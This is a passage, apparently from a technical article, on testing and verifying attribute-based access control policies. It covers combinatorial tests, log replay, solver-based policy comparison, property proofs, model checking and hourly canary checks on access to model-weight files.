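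The first case is needed because a policy that refuses everything would pass the other four. The tests should go through a real policy enforcement point (PEP) as well as the policy decision point (PDP), since the PEP determines how errors are handled.

Hand-written cases tend to miss unusual combinations. Combinatorial testing, which SP 800-192 also covers, chooses a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any few attributes. Five attributes with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests can include every pair of values from any two attributes. Those tests can still miss a fault that appears only when three or four attributes have particular values, as one in the Atlas rule might. If the PDP can evaluate all 1,024 combinations in a second, there is no reason to sample. Sampling is more useful when each test has to go through a slow storage service.

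### Replaying requests and comparing policies

A replay runs logged requests through the new policy and lists the decisions that change. At 10,000 requests a day, a month's log holds 300,000 requests. If a new rule changes 0.1% of the decisions, reviewers have 300 to check. They should start with those that change from refuse to permit.

The log has to include the attribute values from the time of each request. Otherwise, the replay would test a researcher's January download against the project they joined in March, and a change caused by the move would look like an effect of the new rule. A replay is good at predicting which staff a new rule will lock out, but much worse at finding access that the rule newly allows, because people rarely request files they know they can't have.

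Suppose an engineer on AWS accidentally adds level 4 to the list for people with clearance 3. If nobody with that clearance asked for a level 4 file last month, the replay shows no change. Comparing the two policies directly would reveal the mistake, because the comparison looks for any possible request that the new policy permits and the old one refuses:

```
find a request where  new policy = permit
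                 and  old policy = refuse

result:  subject.clearance = 3,  resource.level = 4,  action = read
```

When there are few possible requests, a program can try them all. For a larger policy, it can translate both versions into logical formulas and have a solver search for values that satisfy the query. Tools for this have existed for two decades. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati mention Margrave, which analyses the effect of changes to XACML policies, and Zelkova, which compares how permissive AWS policies are. They also mention Cedar, a policy language designed to be easy to analyse.

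### Proving that a rule always holds

Comparison can't find a fault that both versions share. For that, the developer has to state a property that every version must satisfy, such as "no contractor reads level 4", and search for a violation:

```
find a request where  subject.type = contractor
                 and  resource.level = 4
                 and  action = read
                 and  decision = permit
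```

If the solver finds a request that violates the property, the result shows which combination of attributes gets through. If it proves that no such request exists, the property holds for every request the formulas describe, including requests nobody has made.

As with prohibitions, a property can hold for the wrong reason. If the directory calls contractors "external", the search above finds nothing, however much access they have. The developer should check that "contractor" is a value the directory uses, and add a second property that at least one custodian can read level 4, because otherwise a policy that refuses everyone would pass.

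Some properties depend on more than one request. "Nobody approves their own download" can be checked on a single request if the approver's name is an attribute, but "no more than two people hold copies at once" depends on what happened earlier. SP 800-192 describes such policies as machines that move between states. A model checker then searches the possible sequences of steps for one that ends in a violation. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, a prototype begun in 2009, combines a model checker with automatic test generation and can write the finished policy in XACML.

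A proof about the rules doesn't cover the data they use. If someone mistakenly records a contractor as an employee, the policy will permit the read and the proven property will still hold. A proof also doesn't cover a storage system that never queries the PDP. To catch those faults after release, a developer can create a fake contractor account and a worthless file labelled level 4, try to read the file every hour through each route that leads to the weights, and alert the security team if an attempt succeeds.
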